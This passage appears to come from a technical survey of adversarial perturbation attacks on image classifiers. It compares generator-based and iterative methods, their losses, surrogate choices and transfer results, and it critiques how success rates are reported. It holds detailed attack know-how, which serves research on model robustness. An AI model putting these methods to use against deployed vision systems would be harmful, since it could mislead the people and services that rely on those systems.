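With Inception-v3, 2D-TGAF beat CGNC by 16 points. When Liu and colleagues replaced the two-dimensional maps with a CLIP vector, the average fell by 6.3 points, less than half of that lead. Masking accounts for much of the rest, since replacing it with CGNC's masking method lowered the average by 9.2 points. With ResNet-152, the maps add 4.3 points, most of the 5.9-point lead over CGNC, and removing masking also lowered the average by 4.3 points.

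The two rows for C-GSP differ because Fang and colleagues list much lower rates on Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2 than Yang and colleagues do. With Yang and colleagues' original figures, CGNC's advantage with Inception-v3 almost disappears. Fang and colleagues may also have compared two different victim networks in the gain they highlight, 21.5 points on DenseNet-121. The C-GSP rate they list for DenseNet-121, 64.2%, is the same as the rate Yang and colleagues measured on DenseNet-201. CGNC reached 82.7% on DenseNet-201, so the gain on that network would be 18.5 points.

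An attacker interested in a single class can train CGNC further with the text for that class fixed. Fang and colleagues did this for five more passes, with masking, and raised the averages to 70.0% with Inception-v3 and 68.8% with ResNet-152. They estimate that for eight classes this takes over 100 fewer passes than training separate generators. But a TTP pass covers only 50,000 photographs. If a CGNC pass covers all 1.2 million ImageNet training images, fine-tuning for one class processes six times as many images as training a TTP generator from scratch. CGNC would then process fewer images than TTP only for large numbers of classes. To cover all of ImageNet, five CGNC generators with 200 classes each would process about 60 million images in training, compared with a billion for TTP.

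### An example image as a guide

The module in *AIM* resizes the guide image, an example of the target class, and computes a scale γ and a shift β from it. These change the feature maps F inside the generator to

γ · F + β.

The constant maps in C-GSP can only add to the next layer's result before the nonlinear function. Scaling can also strengthen some of the photograph's features and suppress others. According to *AIM*, earlier generators mainly tried to reduce overfitting to the surrogate and the training images, and neglected additional information about the meaning of the target.

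The experiments used ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169 as surrogates, a perturbation budget of 16, and both convolutional networks and transformers as victims. AIM appears to train a separate generator for each of three target classes, so the guide image adds detail about the target class rather than selecting it. The ablations compared losses and choices of guide image, but none removed the module, so they do not show how much of the improved transfer comes from the guide.

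### Generators against iterative attacks

A 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes three targeted generators, AIM, TTP and M3D. M3D trains its generator against two surrogates and reduces the disagreement between them. All attacks had a budget of 16, and the iterative ones ran for 300 steps. The last column averages the published success rates on seven undefended classifiers, four of them transformers, and excludes ResNet-50, the benchmark's default surrogate.

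| Attack | Type | ResNet-50 | Seven other classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | Iterative | 100.0% | 77.6% |
| M3D | Generator | 88.5% | 61.9% |
| Everywhere | Iterative | 99.8% | 54.0% |
| CFM | Iterative | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| TTP | Generator | 71.1% | 36.6% |
| AIM | Generator | 69.4% | 28.7% |
| Logit | Iterative | 57.2% | 14.6% |

L2T, the best iterative attack, is well ahead of the best generator, even though it was designed for untargeted attacks. It computes its gradients on images altered by combinations of transformations. The generator M3D did better than Everywhere and CFM, two iterative methods designed for targeted attacks. Everywhere attacks many local regions of the image at once, and CFM mixes features of clean images into those of the perturbed one.

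Wang and colleagues warn against comparing attacks of different types directly, partly because attackers can combine them. Their running times also differ greatly. Yang and colleagues measured about 15 milliseconds per image for a generator and 3.9 seconds for 300 steps of the Logit attack against Inception-v3. Many newer iterative attacks take even longer because they compute gradients for several altered copies of the image at each step.

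The benchmark may also underestimate the generators. TTP reached 71.1% on ResNet-50 here, but 97.0% in its original tests, which used the same budget and also had ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Both TTP and M3D did slightly better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, which is odd if ResNet-50 supplied the gradients. Perhaps the generators were trained against older ResNet-50 weights than those in the test. The Logit attack's 57.2% is also far below the 95.7% to 99.6% that Yang and colleagues measured on their surrogates, so the problem may not be limited to generators.

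The benchmark does not include C-GSP, CGNC or 2D-TGAF. Their own papers report very large leads over iterative attacks, but the strongest iterative attacks in those comparisons were Logit and SU. SU averaged only 5.4% on the benchmark's seven classifiers, so beating it is weak evidence of how the conditional generators would compare with L2T.

Four of the five defences stopped nearly all of these targeted attacks. None of the seven attacks in the table succeeded more than 0.2% of the time against an adversarially trained classifier, or more than 3.5% against three other defences. HGD, which tries to remove the perturbation before classification, was much less effective. Against it, M3D reached its target on 80.2% of images and L2T on 86.8%.

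## Making the pattern work on classifiers not used in training

A generator learns only from the gradients of its surrogate classifier. Some of the weaknesses it finds are common to many classifiers and others are specific to the surrogate, but the basic fooling loss rewards both equally. Poursaeed and colleagues used the fooling rate to measure how well universal patterns with an ℓ2 budget of 2000 transfer.

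| Surrogate | Victim VGG-16 | Victim VGG-19 | Victim ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 93.9% | 89.6% | 52.2% |
| VGG-19 | 88.0% | 94.9% | 49.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 31.9% | 30.6% | 79.5% |
| VGG-16 and VGG-19 | 90.5% | 90.1% | 54.1% |

VGG-19 is VGG-16 with three extra convolutional layers, so the two probably share many weaknesses. Patterns trained on VGG-16 lose only 4 percentage points on VGG-19 but lose 42 on ResNet-152, whose layers differ in kernel size, stride and connections. The 52.2% rate on ResNet-152 is still far above the 10% that random noise of the same length achieved on CaffeNet, so the generator learned a lot that carries over.

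ResNet-152 was a good surrogate for the image-dependent generators of Naseer and colleagues, although it looks like a poor one in this table. Their generator trained against ResNet-152 fooled VGG-16 on 95.4% of images, while the one trained against VGG-16 fooled ResNet-152 on only 52.6%. A transfer table for one kind of generator is therefore a poor guide to choosing a surrogate for another kind.

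### Training against several surrogates

The most direct remedy is to add up the losses from several surrogates:

L = λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + … + λₘLₘ.

Exploiting a peculiarity of one network lowers only that network's term in the loss, so a pattern must exploit a weakness the networks share to lower every term. Poursaeed and colleagues choose the weights λ according to how hard each surrogate is to fool. Training on VGG-16 and VGG-19 together gained only 2 points on ResNet-152, probably because the two surrogates are similar.

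Mopuri and colleagues trained NAG against a more varied set of classifiers (VGG-F, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) and tested it on CaffeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. The average fooling rate was 76.40%, compared with 71.26% when NAG was trained against VGG-16 alone and 60% to 62% when it was trained against any one of the other three.

The gain may be larger than these 5 points, because in the paper's full transfer table the VGG-16 patterns average 64.4% on the same three victims, not 71.26%. However, each victim has a close relative among the four surrogates. According to that table, an attacker who guessed the victim's family and used the matching surrogate (VGG-F for CaffeNet, VGG-16 for VGG-19 and ResNet-50 for ResNet-152) would average 73.6%, only about 3 points less than the joint generator.

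Zhang, Li and colleagues also trained a joint BIA generator against four surrogates at once: VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169. The victims perform tasks other than ImageNet classification: CIFAR-10, SVHN (digits from house numbers) and three fine-grained tasks (bird species, car and aircraft models). They compared the joint generator only with the one trained on VGG-16, but their results for the one trained on DenseNet-169 allow a second comparison. The table gives the victims' accuracy after the attack, so lower is better for the attacker. The last column averages the accuracy of the SENet-154 victims on the three fine-grained tasks.

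| Surrogate | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Fine-grained tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 57.4% | 90.4% | 61.1% |
| DenseNet-169 | 72.0% | 86.1% | 33.9% |
| All four | 55.0% | 85.9% | 37.5% |

On the fine-grained tasks, the generator trained on all four surrogates does much better than the one trained on VGG-16 alone, but slightly worse than the one trained on DenseNet-169 alone. On CIFAR-10, VGG-16 is the better of these two single surrogates. The joint generator comes close to the best single-surrogate result in each column, so its main benefit here is that the attacker doesn't have to know which surrogate suits the victim.

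Joint training takes more computation, because every batch has to pass through every surrogate. Mopuri and colleagues had to use smaller batches to fit seven classifiers into memory. Joint training also weakens the attack on each surrogate. Their seven-surrogate generator had an average fooling rate of 80.1% on the seven networks, while seven separate generators, each tested on its own surrogate, averaged 88.0%. Attack time does not change, since the attacker still runs only one generator.

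### The relativistic loss

Naseer and colleagues kept a single surrogate and changed the loss. Plain cross-entropy training maximises −log softmax(a′)_y, where a′ is the list of class scores for the perturbed image and y is the label of the clean one. Their relativistic loss first subtracts the clean image's scores, a:

L = −log softmax(a′ − a)_y.

The generator trains to maximise this value. Suppose the clean image scores 10 for "viper", 2 for "hyena" and 1 for "hamper", and the perturbation has not yet changed these scores. The classifier is almost certain of "viper", so the slope of the plain cross-entropy on the viper score has a magnitude of only 0.0005. The relativistic loss applies softmax to the differences between the perturbed and clean scores. All three differences are zero, so each class gets a probability of one third, and the slope has a magnitude of 0.67. With 1,000 classes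 it would be 0.999. If the perturbed scores later reach 4, 6 and 1, the magnitude is 0.88 for the plain cross-entropy and almost 1 for the relativistic loss.

The relativistic loss gives every image almost equal weight, whereas plain cross-entropy gives most weight to images that already fool the surrogate. In a test with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and paintings as training images, switching from cross-entropy to the relativistic loss raised the fooling rate on four other classifiers by 7 to 9 percentage points, for example from 66.5% to 75.2% on DenseNet-121.

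But plain cross-entropy is a weak baseline, because the losses of NAG and of Poursaeed and colleagues correct the same imbalance in other ways. *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2021) compared three generators: CDA, which uses the relativistic loss; LTP, the paper's own method; and the generator of Poursaeed and colleagues, later called GAP. Each was trained against five ImageNet classifiers in turn, with an ℓ∞ budget of 10 and four sets of training images. The table gives the average fooling rate on the classifiers other than the surrogate. The paper's averages for comics, paintings and X-rays are higher because they include the surrogate.

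| Training images | GAP | CDA | LTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million ImageNet photographs | 73.5% | 76.5% | 86.8% |
| 40,000 comics | 71.3% | 75.8% | 88.6% |
| 80,000 paintings | 66.5% | 71.3% | 85.0% |
| About 10,000 chest X-rays | 37.8% | 37.2% | 56.7% |

CDA is 3 to 5 points ahead of GAP with photographs, comics and paintings, and slightly behind with X-rays. The relativistic loss thus helps in both papers, but the gain is smaller in the second, as one would expect if GAP kept its original logarithmic loss in the comparison.

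### Training on comics, paintings and X-rays

The same table shows that the training images don't have to closely resemble the photographs under attack. With all three methods, training on 40,000 comics worked about as well as training on 1.2 million photographs. Comics can be used because the surrogate assigns one of its 1,000 labels even to a comic, and the generator can learn to change that label. More images help only up to a point. In a test with SqueezeNet as the surrogate, all three methods stopped improving at around 5,000 photographs.

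Training a generator on X-rays instead of photographs lowers the rates by 30 to 39 points. Nakka and Salzmann compared the feature maps that each kind of image activates most strongly in DenseNet-121. The maps for paintings largely matched those for photographs, but the maps for X-rays matched less well. If an image hardly activates the features that matter for photographs, a generator trained on it learns little about disturbing them.

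In a harder test, Naseer and colleagues also replaced the surrogate. They trained generators against CheXNet, which detects pneumonia in X-rays, and used them to attack ImageNet classifiers. The paper's headline fooling rate of about 88% comes from this test, but each pixel could change by up to 32 levels, and at that limit Gaussian noise alone fooled VGG-19 on 61.1% of photographs. With the usual limit of 10, the generator trained on X-rays fooled ResNet-50 on 22.0% of photographs, compared with 18.1% for noise and 33.7% for a generator trained on comics.

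In a similar test with a budget of 10, Nakka and Salzmann measured average fooling rates of 68.5% for LTP, 59.0% for GAP and 50.0% for CDA. CDA's relativistic loss was therefore a disadvantage with this surrogate. LTP's result is less surprising given that CheXNet's training started from ImageNet weights. If those weights still shape its middle layers, an attack on those layers exploits some information about the victim classifiers.

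### Smoothing for adversarially trained victims

Naseer and colleagues found that the best settings differ for ordinary and adversarially trained victims. Longer training made their patterns stronger against ordinary classifiers but weaker against adversarially trained ones. Blurring the generator's output with a 3 × 3 Gaussian filter had the opposite effect. With paintings as training images, Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16, blurring raised the average fooling rate on three adversarially trained networks from 69.6% to 81.7% and lowered it on three ordinary ones from 99.5% to 96.6%.

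They suggest that the two kinds of classifier rely on different features. The patterns from early in training are smoother, which fits the result for blurring. An attacker who does not know how the victim was trained has to choose between the two settings. Zhang, Li and colleagues confirmed that blurring weakens the attack on ordinary classifiers. With DenseNet-169 as the surrogate, CDA reduced accuracy on the fine-grained tasks to 61.9% without blurring, but only to 68.8% with it.

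### Attacking features instead of labels

LTP and BIA ignore the surrogate's labels altogether. They compare the feature maps f_ℓ that the surrogate computes at some layer ℓ for the clean image x and the perturbed image x′:

LTP maximises ‖f_ℓ(x) − f_ℓ(x′)‖²,
BIA minimises cos( f_ℓ(x), f_ℓ(x′) ).

The cosine depends on the direction of the feature vector but not its length. For example, a clean image might give (3, 4) in a layer with two features. A perturbation that changes these to (6, 8) has a squared distance of 25, which LTP rewards, but the cosine is still 1, so BIA does not reward it. A change to (0, 5) has a squared distance of only 10 but lowers the cosine to 0.8. BIA therefore favours changing which features are active over making all of them stronger.

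LTP averaged 86.8% on ImageNet, 10 points above CDA and 13 above GAP. The choice of surrogate made a larger difference than the choice of loss. LTP averaged 71.6% on other classifiers with VGG-16 as its surrogate and 94.9% with DenseNet-121.

Disturbed features can also harm networks built for tasks other than classification. Nakka and Salzmann used generators trained on ImageNet photographs, with a budget of 16, to attack four object detectors, which locate and label the objects in a picture. The detectors' average precision score fell from 62.7 to 9.3 with LTP, and to about 14.5 with GAP and CDA.

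### Which layer to attack

Nakka and Salzmann explain the choice of a middle layer by what the filters in each layer respond to. The first layers detect edges and colours, which are similar in all classifiers but take a larger perturbation to disturb. The last layers respond to whole objects, so their features depend on the architecture and the task. The middle layers respond to textures, which the perturbation can change within its budget and which many networks represent in similar ways.

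In tests of about five layers per surrogate, the best layer did not depend on the victim. An attacker can therefore choose the layer once, by testing on any second classifier. In VGG-16, BIA attacks the output of the third pooling layer, and LTP attacks the convolution that follows it. In ResNet-152, LTP attacks a later stage than BIA.

The layer tests of Zhang, Li and colleagues give a less simple picture. With ResNet-152, the best layer depended on how far the victim's task was from ImageNet:

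| Victims | Best results from |
|---|---|
| Low-resolution tasks such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN | An early layer (Conv2_3) |
| Birds, cars and aircraft | A middle layer (Conv3_8) |
| Other ImageNet classifiers | Deep layers such as Conv5_3 |

The last row conflicts with Nakka and Salzmann's view that deep features transfer poorly between architectures. But according to both papers, deep features are a bad choice when the victim's task is unknown. A middle layer is safer in that case.

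### Random normalisation and attention weighting

Zhang, Li and colleagues added two optional modules to BIA. Random normalisation changes the brightness and contrast of the clean and perturbed images before they enter the surrogate:

RN(x) = σ · (x − μ′) / σ′ + μ.

Here μ and σ are the usual ImageNet mean and standard deviation. The program draws μ′ at random from values around 0.50 and σ′ from values around 0.75 to imitate image sets with other statistics.

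The formula may also help for a simpler reason. It cancels the surrogate's usual normalisation, so the network receives (x − μ′) / σ′. For the red channel, it divides by about 0.75 instead of 0.229, which leaves less than a third of the usual contrast. A change of 10 levels then affects the surrogate about as much as a change of 3 levels normally would, so the generator has to find stronger patterns. The tuning results fit this explanation. Raising the average σ′ from 0.25, which is close to normal contrast, to 0.75 lowered accuracy on the fine-grained tasks by a further 3.2 points.

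With VGG-19 as the surrogate, BIA alone reduced accuracy on the fine-grained tasks to 58.7%. Adding random normalisation reduced it further, to 47.8%, but ordinary data augmentation (random cropping, flipping and colour changes) weakened the attack, leaving accuracy at 62.3%.

Attention weighting averages the C feature maps of the clean image at the attacked layer,

A = |f₁ + f₂ + … + f_C| / C,

and multiplies both sets of features by A before taking the cosine. Positions where many maps respond, usually on the object, then count more than positions where only a few do. This works only if the program computes one cosine over the whole stack of maps. If it computed a separate cosine at each position, the weight would cancel out.

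Averaged over the four surrogates, attention weighting lowered accuracy on the fine-grained tasks from 46.5% to 36.4%, and random normalisation lowered it to 39.3%. On the low-resolution tasks, random normalisation improved the attack by almost 3 points, while attention weighting did not improve it. Five training runs with VGG-16 gave standard deviations of about 2 points or less, so the larger gains are not due to chance. Using both modules together improved the attack with ResNet-152 on the fine-grained tasks but was less effective with DenseNet-169, apparently because random normalisation weakens that network's response to the object.

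### Results on unfamiliar tasks

The clearest evidence for feature losses comes from attacks on classifiers trained for other tasks. Zhang, Li and colleagues ran this test with DenseNet-169 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 10. Each cell gives average accuracy after the attack. DIM, SSP and PGD are iterative attacks, and each ran for 100 steps. DIM randomly transforms the image at each step, and SSP attacks features.

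| Attack | Four low-resolution tasks | Three fine-grained tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4% | 90.9% |
| PGD | 76.8% | 84.1% |
| DIM | 73.0% | 68.1% |
| SSP | 70.9% | 48.7% |
| CDA | 65.1% | 61.91% |
| BIA | 66.7% | 29.23% |
| BIA with random normalisation | 62.9% | 27.7% |
| BIA with attention weighting | 67.3% | 20.8% |

On the fine-grained tasks, attacking features instead of labels lowered accuracy by about 35 more points for iterative attacks (SSP compared with PGD) and 33 more for generators (BIA compared with CDA). Using a generator instead of an iterative attack lowered accuracy by about 20 more points with either kind of loss. The attacks differ in other details too, but the choice of loss seems to matter more than the use of a generator, and the two effects seem roughly additive.

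The low-resolution tasks were much harder to attack. BIA did slightly worse than CDA on them with this surrogate, although it did better with the other three surrogates. On SVHN, even the best version in this test only reduced accuracy from 96.0% to 81.5%.

BIA's advantage also depends on training with ImageNet. When Zhang, Li and colleagues trained it on 5,794 bird photographs against a bird classifier, it still beat CDA on cars, aircraft and ImageNet. But on CIFAR-10, both methods left accuracy at about 83%. The researchers recommend training on a large collection such as ImageNet, though this experiment changed both the surrogate and the images.

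Against classifiers trained on ImageNet, a good iterative attack can compete with a generator. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the iterative attack DIM lowered the average accuracy of seven ImageNet classifiers to 18.59%. The generator BIA lowered it to 24.86% in its basic form and 17.87% with random normalisation. These averages include the surrogate. Without it, DIM and the best version of BIA are half a percentage point apart, which is within the variation between training runs. With DenseNet-169 as the surrogate, both extended versions of BIA lowered average accuracy to about 7.4%, compared with 11.4% for DIM.

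Feature losses also help in targeted attacks. Wang and colleagues report that methods using intermediate features consistently transfer better than those using the final scores.

### Surrogates trained without labels

The surrogates described so far were all trained on labelled photographs. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses two transformers trained without labels. DINO was trained to give matching outputs for different views of the same image, which favours overall shape. MAE was trained to fill in hidden parts of an image, which favours local texture. Wu and colleagues call their attack dSVA and expect a pattern that disturbs both kinds of feature to work on more classifiers.

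A transformer represents each patch of the image as a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, it computes three further lists from each token: a query, a key and a value. Matching the queries against the keys determines how much attention each patch pays to the others, and the values are the information that then passes between patches. dSVA trains a ResNet generator in four steps:

1. Pass the clean and perturbed images through DINO and MAE.
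2. Take DINO's keys and MAE's queries from the second-to-last layer.
3. Weight each patch by the attention it receives from the transformer's summary token.
4. Minimise the cosine similarity between clean and perturbed features, giving both transformers equal weight.

The published loss also multiplies the attention weights by 100, but this factor cancels in a cosine and has no effect.

Experiments support several of these choices. Attacking the complete tokens, as earlier feature losses would, worked less well than attacking keys or queries, especially with MAE. The attack grew stronger towards the deeper layers but weakened at the last one. Middle layers are therefore not always the best target in transformers, although the victims in this test were all ImageNet classifiers, for which Zhang, Li and colleagues also found deep layers best. Attention weighting helped when DINO or MAE was the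 only surrogate, but sometimes weakened the attack slightly when both were used together. It was harmful with a transformer trained on labels.

The table shows average fooling rates on 1,000 photographs with a budget of 10. ViT-B/16 is a transformer trained on labels, with the same architecture as DINO and MAE. MLP-Mixer processes patches with dense layers and no attention.

| Attack | Surrogate | Six convolutional victims | Five transformers | MLP-Mixer |
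|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | DenseNet-169 | 85.9% | 41.0% | 52.0% |
| BIA | DenseNet-169 | 83.9% | 22.9% | 39.0% |
| CDA | ViT-B/16 | 84.7% | 63.6% | 80.6% |
| BIA | ViT-B/16 | 34.5% | 13.2% | 40.7% |
| dSVA | DINO | 78.8% | 45.9% | 78.8% |
| dSVA | MAE | 83.4% | 48.1% | 56.6% |
| dSVA | DINO and MAE | 91.7% | 63.6% | 85.4% |

dSVA has the best results overall, but on the five transformers it only ties with CDA trained against an ordinary ViT-B/16. Replacing DenseNet-169 with that transformer raised CDA's rate on them by almost 23 points, without any change to the loss. Much of dSVA's lead over the older generators therefore comes from using a transformer as the surrogate. Its advantage over CDA with ViT-B/16 is 7 points on convolutional networks and, on six adversarially trained networks, 12 points (73.3% against 61.1%).

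Using two surrogates also helps a lot: training on both transformers gained an average of 14 points over training on one, across all twelve victims. This is the most widely confirmed gain in the section, since Poursaeed and colleagues, Mopuri and colleagues, and Zhang, Li and colleagues all found some benefit too. The advantage of surrogates trained without labels has less support. In the dSVA paper's ablation, DINO and MAE each beat the transformer trained with labels on every victim under the same loss. The only similar evidence from another method is that the targeted generator TTP also transferred well with a surrogate trained without labels.

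The table also weakens the case for feature losses on ImageNet. Against convolutional victims, BIA beat CDA by 10 points when the surrogate was VGG-19, tied with it for ResNet-152 and lost by 2 points for DenseNet-169. Similarly, in the original BIA experiments, BIA clearly led CDA for VGG-16 but barely led it for DenseNet-169. Only LTP was far ahead on ImageNet with nearly every surrogate, and that result comes from its own paper. BIA's sharp drop with ViT-B/16 may mean that a loss designed for convolutional feature maps must be adapted to work on transformers.

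### Using the generator's own features

A loss can also act on the features inside the generator, which makes sense because the analysis of BIA's blocks suggested that transfer depends on what the generator's shrinking layers extract. *Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes one such design, CD-MTA. Its generator takes a photograph and an example image of the target class, and its encoder turns each into 256 feature maps of 56 × 56. One loss trains the whole generator on clean inputs, and another is computed by feeding the perturbed image back into the encoder.

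When both losses updated the encoder, it failed to learn to extract features from the target images. The researchers attribute this to the mixture of clean and perturbed inputs, since the encoder only needs to process clean images during an attack. They solved the problem by freezing the encoder for the second loss, which then trains only the later layers. Freezing also prevents the encoder from lowering the loss by representing the perturbed image differently without improving the perturbation.

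It is unclear whether such a loss improves transfer by itself, because CD-MTA also changes how the generator receives its target. A direct test would train an existing generator such as BIA with and without the loss, using the same surrogate and training images, and compare the fooling rates on unseen classifiers.

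## Judging how strong the attack is

Two papers can test similar attacks on the same classifier and publish success rates many percentage points apart because they count success differently or allow different perturbation sizes. These differences are often as large as a new method's improvement over an old one.

### What a success rate counts

A classifier with 75% accuracy on 1,000 clean images gets 250 of them wrong before any attack, so even a perturbation of all zeros has an attack success rate (also called the error rate) of 25%. Its fooling rate is 0%, because it changes none of the classifier's predicted labels.

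Suppose a real perturbation changes the labels of 450 of the 750 correctly classified images and 200 of the 250 misclassified ones. Of those 200, 20 end up with the correct label.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on images the classifier had right | 450 / 750 | 60% |
| Fooling rate | (450 + 200) / 1,000 | 65% |
| Error rate | (450 + 250 − 20) / 1,000 | 68% |

The error rate exceeds the fooling rate by the share of images that keep their wrong label, minus the share that the perturbation corrects. Here that is 5% minus 2%, or 3 points.

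The fooling rate and the error rate converge as an attack gets stronger, because a strong attack leaves few labels unchanged. Poursaeed and colleagues reported both rates for their image-dependent generator against VGG-19. With perturbation budgets of 7, 10 and 13, the fooling rates were 68.4%, 84.1% and 90.7%, and the error rates were 71.2%, 85.4% and 91.4%. The choice of measure therefore matters most for weak attacks and for defended classifiers.

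Some papers give only the accuracy before and after the attack. In *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026) searched for universal patterns with a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients. Their pattern lowered the accuracy of ViT-B/16, a transformer, from 81.1% to 58.2%. The error rate after the attack was 41.8%, but it was already 18.9% before, so the attack added 22.9 points. On ResNet-50, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 30.9%, so the attack added 45.2 points.

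### Budgets, images and classifiers

Papers on universal patterns mostly use an ℓ∞ budget of 10 levels, while many transfer papers use 16. Against VGG-19, Poursaeed and colleagues' generator gained 22 percentage points when the budget rose from 7 to 13, a larger gain than most new methods make over their predecessors. Results with different budgets are therefore not comparable, even if everything else matches.

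The genetic algorithm has no hard budget. It subtracts a penalty from a pattern's score if the norm exceeds a threshold, which falls from 85 to 35 during the search. A pattern may exceed the threshold if it fools enough images to make up for the penalty. Comparing the algorithm's results with those for a strict limit of 10 levels therefore requires measuring the finished pattern.

The fewer the test images, the more a difference in success rate may be due to chance. At a success rate of 75%, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 images and 0.2 with 50,000. The source of the training images can also matter. Hayes and Danezis split ImageNet's validation set, using 40,000 images to train the UAN and 10,000 to test it, while Mopuri and colleagues trained NAG on images from the classifier's own training set. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) accounts for one such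 difference by listing attacks that use ImageNet training data separately from those that need no data.

Later papers also copy results under the wrong classifier. Poursaeed and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 and compared their result with an older one for GoogLeNet (Inception-v1), acknowledging the mismatch in a footnote. *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) then listed the Inception-v3 figure, 82.7%, in a GoogLeNet column and NAG's CaffeNet result under AlexNet. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) repeated both entries. The CaffeNet mix-up probably does little harm because CaffeNet is a close variant of AlexNet, but Inception-v3 is much deeper than GoogLeNet.

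### The early universal attacks side by side

These warnings apply to the published results below, which are for universal patterns against VGG-19 with an ℓ∞ budget of 10. GAP is the generator of Poursaeed and colleagues, and the last row shows the search algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

| Attack | Published result | Measure | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAN | 84.6% | Error rate | 10,000 |
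| NAG | 83.78% | Fooling rate | 50,000 |
| GAP | 80.1% | Fooling rate | 50,000 |
| Original iterative method | 77.8% | Fooling rate | 50,000 |

The UAN's lead over NAG disappears after a rough conversion of its error rate to a fooling rate. On VGG-19, GAP's image-dependent attack had an error rate near 85% and a fooling rate 1.3 points lower. If the same gap applies to the UAN, its fooling rate is about 83%.

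NAG's figure is an average over 100 patterns, with a standard deviation of 2.45 points, while GAP's comes from one pattern. If NAG's rates are normally distributed, about one NAG pattern in 15 is no better than GAP's, and the best of the 100 would reach about 90%. A paper that used an identical generator but reported only its best pattern would therefore appear to beat NAG by 6 points.

The table also overstates the advantage of generators over the original method. Hayes and Danezis ran that method in their own setup, where it produced an error rate of 82.3% on VGG-19. The UAN led by only 2 points on that classifier and by 0.2 points on ResNet-152. Under the ℓ2 budget, the original method was ahead on two of the three ImageNet classifiers, including VGG-19, where it led by 88.6% to 86.0%.

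### Generators against direct optimisation

Later methods optimise a single pattern directly and are far more effective than the original algorithm. The simplest, stochastic PGD (SPGD), updates one shared pattern with PGD's sign steps, using gradients averaged over a batch of images.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues found a weakness in this procedure. Suppose one batch gives a pixel a gradient of −0.01 and the next gives 1.00. The signs are −1 and +1, so the two steps cancel, even though the second gradient is a hundred times larger. Their method, stochastic gradient aggregation (SGA), makes trial steps on many small batches, adds up the gradients, and takes the sign of the sum. Here the sum is 0.99, so the pixel moves up.

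DM-UAP, from Zhang, Xu and colleagues, makes the task harder during training. For each batch, it takes ten gradient steps on a copy of the surrogate's weights and ten on the images, all of which make the classifier more confident in the original labels. It then updates the pattern against the altered weights and images. Each batch starts from the original weights, and the permitted alterations grow as training proceeds.

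These are the published fooling rates on the surrogate, with a perturbation budget of 10. SGA includes momentum, which carries part of each step into the next.

| Attack | Type | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original iterative method | Direct | 78.9% | 78.3% | 77.8% | 84.0% |
| NAG | Generator | 90.4% | 77.6% | 83.8% | 87.2% |
| GAP | Generator | – | 83.7% | 80.1% | – |
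| SGA | Direct | 92.1% | 98.4% | 97.7% | 94.0% |
| DM-UAP | Direct | 93.3% | 98.4% | 97.8% | 92.9% |

The newer direct methods, SGA and DM-UAP, lead NAG by 14 to 21 percentage points on the two VGG networks and by 2 to 7 on the others. All three methods used 10,000 training images, so the amount of data cannot explain the gap. SGA and DM-UAP perform about equally well. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report averages over five classifiers of 95.92% for DM-UAP and 94.98% for SGA, but they ran SGA without momentum. The SGA paper lists 95.93% with momentum.

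Both papers also report tests of the methods with only 500 training images. The table gives the average fooling rate over five classifiers, each attacked with a pattern made for it.

| Attack | Tests by Liu, Zhong and colleagues | Tests by Zhang, Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Original iterative method | 28.7% | 27.1% |
| SPGD | 63.0% | 60.4% |
| GAP | 65.6% | 56.5% |
| SGA | 78.6% | 77.9% |
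| DM-UAP | – | 92.3% |

GAP beats SPGD in one set of tests and loses in the other, so the generator has no clear advantage here. On ResNet-152, however, GAP did about twice as well as SPGD in both papers (47% to 48% against 19% to 23%). A convolutional generator tends to produce repeating textures, which may keep it from overfitting the few training images. SGA and especially DM-UAP achieve more by improving the optimisation.

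Results from someone else's rerun of an older method need particular care. With 10,000 training images, the original iterative method had a fooling rate of 84.0% on ResNet-152 in its own paper, but Liu, Zhong and colleagues got 79.4% when they reran it, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues got 57.4%. Reruns of GAP on VGG-19 gave 79.1% and 82.3%, close to the original 80.1%.

Transfer is the one area where a generator may still be ahead. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, NAG fooled GoogLeNet on 74.5% of images and ResNet-152 on 65.4%, compared with 59.9% and 55.8% for DM-UAP. But with GoogLeNet as the surrogate, DM-UAP did far better on VGG-16, fooling it on 81.5% of images compared with 56.4% for NAG. The comparison is also uncertain because neither of the later papers ran NAG, the classifiers' weights may differ between papers, and Hayes and Danezis failed to replicate NAG. For someone who needs one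 strong pattern for a known classifier, optimising the pattern directly is the better choice.

### A baseline that needs no training

Random noise is too weak a baseline for universal patterns. Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, used formulas from computer graphics that draw natural-looking textures such as wood or marble. One of them, Perlin noise, interpolates smoothly between random gradients on a grid and adds up several layers at finer and finer scales. If S(x, y) is the sum at one pixel, the pattern is

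G(x, y) = sin(2π · φ · S(x, y)),

where φ sets how many bands appear. The whole pattern depends on four settings: two wavelengths, the number of layers and φ. An attacker needs neither a surrogate nor training images to draw one.

Co and colleagues tested randomly chosen patterns on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and five networks, one of them adversarially trained. On average, a pattern fooled a network on more than half the images, and some patterns fooled a network on up to 90%. The patterns were far more effective than noise that sets every value to plus or minus ε at random.

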